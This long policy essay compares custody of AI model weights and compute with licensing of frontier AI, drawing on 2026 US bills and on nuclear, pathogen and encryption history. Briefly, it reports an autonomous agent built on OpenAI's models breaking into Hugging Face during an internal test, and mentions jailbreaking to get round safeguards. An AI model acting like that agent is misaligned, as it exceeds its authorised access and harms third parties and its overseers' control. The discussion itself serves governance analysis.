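# Can custody of model weights or compute replace licensing in controlling frontier AI?

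## What custody and licensing each control

Custody is physical or technical possession of an item, with the power to decide who can reach or use it. Licensing is a legal requirement to get permission before an activity or transfer. The authority that grants permission can attach conditions to it and can later withdraw it. For example, someone who keeps explosives in a locked store has custody of them. A law that forbids blasting without a permit is a form of licensing, and it applies even to people whose explosives the government has never seen.

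The choice between custody and licensing in AI concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. A government might fear that such a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. It might try to hold the model's weights or the compute needed to train and run it, or rely on a trusted company to do so. It might also let companies build and sell such models under a licence.

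### What there is to hold

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. They amount to a single computer file, though a developer may keep several copies, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States, treats possessing the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, but without the bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike most dangerous goods, weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the owner's file in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

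"Training compute" can mean either the chips on which a developer trains a model or the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a training run takes. Only the chips can be held in custody, but lawmakers can use the number of operations to set a threshold above which training needs permission.

With hosted access, people use a model through a website or a programming interface while the weights stay on the holder's machines. The holder can watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and can't cut off access for people who already have a copy.

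### Four arrangements

Model weights or chips can be held under four arrangements. Under state custody, a government holds them, as the US government held nuclear material in the early Cold War. Under unlicensed private custody, a company holds them, and the law doesn't require it to get permission before building or using them. Under licensed private custody, a company holds them but may do with them only what a regulator has approved. Under open release, anyone can have them.

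"Custody instead of licensing" can therefore mean two very different proposals. The state could take over the weights, or the companies that have them now could keep them and be trusted to guard them, in either case without a licence. State custody removes the commercial pressure to release early, but it leaves the operator to supervise itself. Unlicensed private custody keeps that pressure. *Certified Safe* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry its tests to meet a launch date.

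In late 2026, the United States was closest to unlicensed private custody. An executive order of June 2 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists the commitment's four promises: internal controls, a team with the power to apply them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team.

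The line between licensed and unlicensed custody is blurred. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that its text is unpublished. Export controls kept two Anthropic models out of use for most of June 2026. A government that can stop a model in this way has much of a licensing authority's power, even if it doesn't call the arrangement licensing.

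### Five ways control can fail

Control over a capability can break down in five ways, and they call for different remedies.

- Theft or leak: an intruder working for a foreign state copies a weights file from a developer's servers, or an employee posts it online.
- Independent reproduction: a rival builds the same capability without taking anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that practically every other frontier company has since replicated the approach, including Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek.
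- Misuse by permitted users: a paying customer of a hosted model "jailbreaks" it, which means wording requests so as to get round its safeguards, and obtains help with a crime.
- Harm by the holder: in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.
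- Onward transfer by an ally: a government receives a copy of the weights from a friendly state and passes it to a contractor or a third country. Chips offer a rough parallel. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China, though Megaspeed is a private firm and not an allied government.

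Custody can replace licensing only if it prevents or limits the failures that licensing would. If a foreign laboratory reproduces a capability on its own, that failure should not count against custody alone, because a domestic licence would not have stopped it either. But custody that only prevents theft does not replace a licence that would have kept a developer from running a dangerous model in-house.

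### What a licensing regime would contain

*Certified Safe* bases most of its design on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft before anyone may sell them. Under this kind of rule, called approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experimental evidence. The proposal would place a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy.

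Under the proposal, a developer must apply for permission to train any model whose planned training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. This threshold comes from a 2023 executive order, and no model had crossed it when the proposal appeared. The application describes the model's design and data, the exact amount of computation, the safety measures, and predictions of the model's capabilities at intermediate points in training. It also covers the security of every site that will hold the model, the code for using it or the credentials for accessing it. The regulator could grade data centres by the strongest attacker they can withstand and allow the more capable models only in the better-defended ones.

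Training takes months, and the regulator carries out inspections throughout. If the model's abilities far exceed the predictions, the regulator can demand stronger security or halt the run. During training, the regulator and developer also draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements that together would make the model fit for release, and plan experiments to test each requirement. The developer runs the experiments after training. The regulator then repeats a sample of them with full access to the model, including its weights.

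Approval comes with a "model deployment card", and deploying the model outside the card's conditions is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, shutdown procedures and security at the sites that run the model. After release, the developer reports incidents and helps with periodic tests, and the regulator inspects. If the regulator finds a breach, it can suspend or revoke the certificate, or fine the developer.

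These provisions cover more than custody does. The site rules address theft, and the deployment card addresses misuse by customers. Unapproved deployment is illegal even inside the company, so the regime also covers harm by the company itself. A domestic rival that reproduces the capability with a training run above the threshold needs its own authorisation, but a foreign rival does not. A condition against passing weights on would be hard to enforce if the recipient were a government.

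Much of the licensing scheme is custody. The licence requires a private holder to secure the weights and show a regulator that the security works. Replacing licensing with custody would in practice mean keeping that security but dropping the tests, conditions of use, inspections and penalties. Those measures have weaknesses too, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges. A firm could secretly run a model for its own purposes, falsify its experimental results, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator examined.

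Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, want to regulate companies instead of models, arguing that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models do. Their illustrative statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They regard training compute as a poor and worsening proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1 performs better when it is given more compute at the time of use, which a training threshold does not measure. The smaller o3-mini, which probably fell below 10^26 FLOP, matched o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Counting training compute is also contentious, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computation that generates synthetic training data, and whether to count twice when a run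 fails and restarts from an earlier point.

Their other argument, that some of the worst risks are not properties of a model, bears directly on custody. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret, and a foreign adversary might use it to train powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the laboratory safe. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead if an algorithmic secret were stolen, because the thief wouldn't need the weights.

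The entity-based design faces objections too. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to look through such structures, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to proliferation. If models well behind the frontier become able to help with biological weapons, rules for the largest spenders will miss many of the people who pose the risk.

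The entity-based design differs from approval regulation mainly in whom and what the law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law would require, which could range from simple disclosure to something like nuclear safety regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. The design counts as licensing only towards the strict end of that range. Bills in Congress already mix the two designs. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes, while Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer.

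The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, comes closer to requiring prior approval. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to submit covered models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

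### The case for each

The strongest argument for custody is that it needs no agreed safety standard. The FAA can require that a twin-engine aircraft, once it is 400 feet above the runway, be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Nobody can yet write a comparable requirement for a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe deep disagreement over how to measure such properties and which of them should cause alarm. A holder who denies everyone access to the weights or compute does not have to resolve that disagreement.

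Custody also acts before any harm occurs. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that insurance and compensation funds assume money can repair the harm afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe. The article concludes that Congress should license frontier AI, but this premise supports custody about as well.

Custody avoids the need for safety standards only while the model stays unused. Once the holder sells hosted access, it has to decide who may use the model for what, and it decides in private. A licensing regime can also begin before detailed rules exist. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments start with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows. They accept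 that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. Their advice also assumes that regulators, who have limited expertise, are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them, which seems plausible but is not certain.

The first argument for licensing is that one rule covers every developer above the threshold, including companies that do not exist yet, whereas a custodian controls only its own copy of the weights. The rule governs what developers do as well as what they hold.

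Licensing can also leave a record that someone can challenge. A regulator that refuses an application has to say so, and a statute can require it to give reasons and allow an appeal. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which would regulate the company itself, that goes far in this direction. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could act only on an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is a high bar.

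Even skeptics of regulation worry about the present alternative to licensing. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute or published reasons. State custody would probably make this worse, because the government would run the models and judge its own conduct, and there would be no license applicant to challenge it in court.

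Neither advantage is automatic. A licensing system with unpublished terms, like the one Conner describes, gives a company little to appeal against. A law's reach depends on how it is drafted. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

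## Historical cases: nuclear material, pathogens and encryption

The United States tried state custody of a dangerous technology in 1946, when Congress made the federal government the sole owner of the material for atomic bombs. Compulsory government ownership lasted eighteen years for civilian material and continues for weapons.

### From monopoly to licence

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave it title to all "fissionable material", which meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Only the Commission could own plants for producing this material, except for research equipment too slow to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Existing owners of the material lost title and received compensation, though the Commission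 could let them keep possession.

Even this monopoly depended on private parties. The Commission could hire contractors to run its plants, provided that they reported on their work, submitted to frequent inspection and followed its security rules. It could also supply researchers and doctors with amounts of nuclear material too small for a bomb, and it had to recall the material from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for a purpose they had not disclosed. For earlier stages of the supply chain, Congress relied on licences from the start. Anyone transferring more than trivial amounts of mined uranium ore needed a licence, and makers of production equipment generally needed one too. State ownership became compulsory at the stage where the material could be used in a weapon.

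The monopoly loosened in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attribute the change mostly to foreign competition. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, even though forecasts of energy demand showed no urgent need for reactors. AEC Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Companies that wanted to build reactors also complained that secrecy kept them from the data they needed. The material was no safer than before, and both superpowers were by then testing thermonuclear weapons.

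Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress kept government title to the material, now called "special nuclear material", but allowed companies to possess it under licence. The Commission could supply material only on conditions that barred users from building a weapon, and licensees could transfer it only as the Act allowed. A commercial reactor licence lasted at most forty years and went only to applicants whose work would serve a useful purpose in proportion to the material it used. Companies under foreign ownership or control were ineligible. The people who operated a reactor's controls needed individual licences. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, enter a plant and take the material back, with compensation for the damage. Foreign governments that received material had to guarantee that they would not use it for weapons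 or let it leave their jurisdiction except as agreed, an early attempt to control onward transfer by allies.

Critics of custody would recognise a flaw in the new system, which had the AEC make weapons, promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Walker and Wellock judge that these jobs proved incompatible in a single agency. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, and the AEC granted the construction permit despite reservations from its own panel of outside safety experts. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate regulator.

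The AEC's own plants were also not licensed by any higher body, and the AEC sometimes did harm there. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State, deliberately released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine from material that had always been in government custody. The test, known as the Green Run, was secret, and people living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released the documents.

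The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (U.S. Congress, 1964) repealed the section that gave the government title to all such material and added ownership to the activities that required a licence. It also stated that it did not reduce the government's existing power to regulate. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called mandatory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that control would continue.

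Cost was another reason to allow private ownership. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) estimates that without it, the government would have had $3 billion to $4 billion tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. Private ownership was optional at first, then became compulsory for power-reactor fuel after June 1973. But the government kept its enrichment plants, which were very hard for anyone else to build. From 1969, a utility could buy its own uranium and pay the AEC to enrich it.

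### Why weapons stayed in government hands

A utility has to hold nuclear fuel to generate electricity, but no private party needs a bomb, so Congress could reserve weapons for the government without depriving anyone of a lawful business. The 1954 Act made it illegal for anyone to make, possess or transfer an atomic weapon outside the government's programme, and the 1964 Act kept that ban.

Physics made it easier to separate civilian nuclear power from weapons. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to only a few percent, which will not explode without further enrichment. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) describe this as a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run a reactor on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. The United States relies on this distinction in its cooperation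 agreements with nearly fifty countries.

Within the US government, custody of nuclear weapons was separate from the authority to use them. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military gained custody of nearly the whole stockpile from the Eisenhower administration onward, but could use the weapons only with the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance. Stationing US weapons with NATO allies made that separation harder to maintain.

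Low-enriched uranium can fuel a reactor but cannot be used directly in a bomb, and frontier models have no equivalent. Unless the developer trains a separate, weaker version for sale, the same weights that answer a customer's chemistry questions might also help a poisoner. A government that wanted to control such a model as it controls a bomb would have to take it away from its civilian users, and there were no comparable users in 1954.

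### Counting material

Once private companies could hold bomb material, the government needed a way to tell whether any had gone missing. It adopted material accountancy, which compares recorded amounts with measured ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that states do not divert it to weapons, applies the same method worldwide.

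The operator divides a plant into areas and measures everything that crosses a boundary. At the start of a period, usually a year or less, it weighs and analyses the stock in each area. It then adds what comes in and subtracts what goes out, including measured waste. The result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At the end of the period the operator measures the stock again. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

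MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments and measured losses) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. The books show 120 kg. If the operator finds 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

The difference is rarely zero, because scales and chemical assays have errors and material sticks to the insides of pipes. So the operator estimates the combined measurement error, and the inspectors check whether the gap is too large for error to explain. If the standard error in this example were 1.5 kg, a gap of 3 kg would call for a closer look but prove little. If it were 0.5 kg, the gap would be six times the error, and the operator would have to find the material or explain its absence. Inspectors also compare the books with shipping records, take their own samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor material between counts.

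The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. This is roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within about a month.

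The method is less reliable in large plants, because measurement error grows with the amount of material processed. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel, and measures it to within 1 percent, has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone who took a little at a time might never show up in the annual balance, so inspectors at such plants rely heavily on cameras and continuous monitoring.

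The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in Apollo, Pennsylvania, showed how accountancy could fail at a licensed company. NUMEC processed highly enriched uranium for the government, including fuel for naval reactors. In 1965 AEC auditors found that about 178 kg had disappeared since the plant opened in 1957. Known processing losses explained part of it, but some 94 kg remained unexplained, well over three significant quantities.

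The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had assumed that companies would look after expensive material if they had to pay for what they lost. NUMEC paid for its missing uranium. The Commission found no evidence of theft and thought that the uranium had probably gone out with the waste or remained in the plant. Some officials at the Central Intelligence Agency suspected that it had reached Israel's weapons programme. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Congress's auditors reviewed the case in 1978 but could not determine what had happened.

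NUMEC is poor evidence for either custody or licensing as a remedy for theft. The company had a licence and the government owned much of the uranium at the time, but neither arrangement kept track of the material. But the accounts did eventually show roughly how much uranium was missing, so the government could estimate how many bombs might be made from it. The AEC tightened its accounting and inspection rules after the loss.

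### International ownership: the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States also proposed international custody. The idea came from a March report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which recommended that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step: uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. Nations could do less dangerous work, such as research with small reactors, under licence from the authority.

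The committee thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries could own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose, and a government could change that purpose overnight. If only the international authority could own such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation. This is one of the best historical arguments for custody, because it lets inspectors check possession instead of having to judge intentions.

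Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones before discussing controls, and keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan never took effect.

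The order of steps was the main obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to disarm with only a promise in return. Better drafting probably could not have bridged that gap, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and American law was moving toward a national monopoly. Truman signed the 1946 Act on 1 August, less than seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

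The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb. The United States had kept custody of its own nuclear material, but spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on the bomb's design, and Soviet reactors had produced the plutonium.

Governments later settled for national ownership with international inspection. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. The Soviet Union and the United States then cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection. Four of the eight countries McNamara had in mind (Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden) never built a bomb.

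Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credits them with helping to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea. It counts Iran as a success "thus far". That judgement now needs more qualification, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025.

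### Pathogens: the anthrax letters

Pathogens are physical, so a laboratory can lock them up like uranium, but they also multiply, so they can be copied like software. Someone who takes a tiny sample from a flask can grow as much as they like, and the loss is too small to detect by weighing. Counting vials can reveal the theft of a whole vial but little else.

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compared genetic variants in the spores with samples from laboratories and traced them to a flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and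 the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

No court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but could not, by themselves, establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government had authorised to handle anthrax, and stronger physical barriers would not have stopped him.

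The licensing rules of the time also had a gap. After a man with white-supremacist links ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, Congress told the health authorities to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only stored one, so the government had no complete list of who held anthrax. In 2002 Congress extended registration to possession and use. It also required each person with access to pass an FBI security check and gave regulators the power to inspect. In 2012 regulators added continuing checks on the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous agents.

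These rules required a licence as well as custody, and extended the licence requirement to individuals. They might not have caught Ivins, who had held a security clearance for years, although the later suitability checks were designed with people like him in mind. Registration did not end careless handling either. In 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had spent about a decade sending out live anthrax that its staff believed was dead.

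The pathogen rules are closer than nuclear accountancy to what a government could do for model weights. Controls on pathogens and on weights both have to rely on vetting the people with access and recording what they do, because inspecting the stock reveals so little.

### Encryption: licensing something that copies

In the 1990s the United States tried to license the export of encryption software, which anyone could copy at no cost. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. In practice they could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found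 one such key by trying possible values on borrowed computers for eight days.

The licence did little to stop individuals. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his company later published the source code of a new version as a book, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into software.

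Large companies, by contrast, complied with the export rules because the government could search their offices and they could lose contracts. Netscape shipped a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a version with weaker encryption abroad. For several years the rules limited the strength of the encryption that American companies gave ordinary users overseas. They also weakened security long afterward. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

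The government also tried a form of custody. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys and release them under a court order. Industry and civil liberties groups objected, few people bought the chip, and the plan failed.

Foreign competition weakened the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein also challenged the controls in court, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a license to publish source code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court decided the case. Most companies could then export strong encryption products after a one-time review. Later that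 year the United States chose a cipher by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

This record is discouraging for anyone who wants to license the distribution of open weights, but it is less relevant to closed models. In 1991, a competent programmer could write strong encryption on a home computer from published mathematics. But training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which the authorities can find and whose owner has a lot to lose.

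### Does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Nuclear material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the holder has less afterwards. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect annual count would find nothing missing. The holder has to catch the copying as it happens, by monitoring who opens the file and what leaves the network.

Weights are also harder to recover than nuclear material. The 1954 Act let the government take back special nuclear material in an emergency, after which the licensee no longer had it. Taking back a hard drive of weights does not show that no other copies exist. Weights also have no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material, because half of a stolen file might be useless, while one complete file is enough to run as many copies as the thief has chips for.

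Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, make the broadest case against comparing AI to nuclear technology. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Nuclear control works as an export cartel, which needs to supply something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips, which smugglers have moved to China in large numbers and which Chinese companies may eventually make themselves. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. Even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

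They recommend standards bodies and existing regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration instead. That advice counts against custody but not against licensing, since the FDA decides which drugs may go on sale.

The argument about gradual value counts both against custody and for it. No single theft of weights would resemble the first Soviet test, but a model that loses its edge within a year or two needs guarding only for that long, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls can gain time before competitors catch up. Temporary custody could therefore be worth having, provided that its holder has a plan for that time.

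Klyman and Piliero also find the differences between nuclear weapons and AI more important than the similarities, but they note that both bombs and large models require finite physical inputs that few actors have in sufficient quantity. Governments can therefore try to control who builds a cutting-edge model. They think it is next to impossible to stop a model from spreading after an open release, so they propose rules on behaviour, such as an agreement between China and the United States to limit AI-driven influence operations. They also want pre-deployment risk assessments in secure facilities, which would bring back much of a licensing regime.

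The case for borrowing more from nuclear controls rests on hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, though chips differ from uranium in other ways. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, draws ideas from arms control but does not treat it as a model to copy. It cites the nuclear arms race as a warning that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology.

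Model weights have more in common with nuclear information than with nuclear material, the comparison both sides tend to make. American law controlled the two separately. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, certain facts about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, even a student with no access to classified files. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The injunction held for about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper published similar details. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared.

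Secrecy about the design could fail in this way without disaster because the plutonium was also in custody, and a reader of the article still had none. If model weights are stolen, less protection remains, because the thief needs only chips, and the chips needed to run a model are much easier to get than those needed to train it.

Zhang and Henderson think the old rule may already apply to AI. If someone could extract weapons secrets from a published model, its weights might be restricted data. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only its outputs would be restricted. They urge the government to set clear thresholds before developers release such models. But they doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct the secrets, and suggest that governments may need to intervene at a later stage.

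## Historical cases with allies: American nuclear weapons in NATO

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shut out allied governments as well as private companies. Britain had been a partner in the wartime bomb project, with scientists at Los Alamos. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Most members of Congress had never heard of that agreement when they voted to stop sharing weapons data with foreign countries. Over the next twenty years the United States gradually let its allies back in while trying to keep custody of the warheads.

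### Britain and France build their own

British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. A year later they gave up the wartime right of consent and agreed that the Belgian Congo's uranium would go to the United States for two years. In return, Britain received some technical information, but none on weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952. The American refusal to share weapons information probably made the work slower and more expensive, but the scientists who had returned from Los Alamos already knew much of what Britain needed.

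Congress changed course in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. It allowed the president to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The condition had the awkward side effect that an ally had to show it could build a weapon without American help before it could receive that help. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It still governs their exchange of designs and materials, and in 2024 they removed its expiry date.

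French governments began working towards a bomb in the mid-1950s. In 1957 and early 1958 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to develop nuclear arms together, but Charles de Gaulle ended the plan after he came to power in June 1958. France tested its own bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. De Gaulle also refused to let the United States store nuclear weapons in France unless France controlled them, so in 1959 the US Air Force began moving about 200 aircraft to Britain and West Germany.

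American secrecy was only one cause of the French programme. In 1956 Washington forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt, and many French politicians concluded that France could not depend on American protection. More generous sharing might not have changed their minds.

The United States and its allies distrusted each other. In September 1962 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which oversaw nuclear policy for Congress, held a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Gunmen had just put seven bullets through de Gaulle's car. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said de Gaulle was almost holding France together by force of personality, and he wanted any agreement with France to take account of whoever might come to power next. Any holder that passes a dangerous capability to a friendly government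 faces the same difficulty, because that government's successors inherit the capability.

### Custody in name only

In December 1957 NATO leaders agreed to stockpile American nuclear weapons for the alliance's forces. Under this arrangement, known as nuclear sharing, allies would supply aircraft, missile crews and bases, and train to deliver the weapons. The United States would keep the warheads until it decided to release them.

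The United States negotiated a separate stockpile agreement with each host. According to a State Department memorandum of February 1961, these agreements made custody an American responsibility but did not define custody or commit the United States to release the weapons at any particular time. A host thus accepted the weapons, and the risk of becoming a target, without any assurance that it could use them.

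Custody had already weakened inside the United States. According to a Pentagon history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), President Eisenhower approved a wider dispersal of weapons in August 1955, but weapons with yields above 600 kilotons stayed in the custody of the civilian AEC, even on military bases. A civilian custodian had to travel with the capsules that held their nuclear material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this slowed everything down, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote in April 1956 that the double arrangement served no real purpose.

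The AEC kept legal custody, but by February 1957 its representatives at all the dispersed sites were officers of the military, the organisation it was supposed to check. Under another agreement, a senior commander could declare a defence emergency, and every finished weapon still in AEC custody would then pass to the military without a specific decision by the president.

Faster weapons made the problem worse in Europe. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of commentary on declassified records, explains that quick reaction required "mating", or attaching the weapon to an allied aircraft on alert or to a missile at its launch site. Some weapons would have to leave American custody before a war started. In January 1960 the State Department defended a plan to put the Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, on British interceptors, which would have taken off with it when an attack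 seemed near. The Joint Committee objected so strongly that the administration put the plan on hold, according to a State Department summary held by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records.

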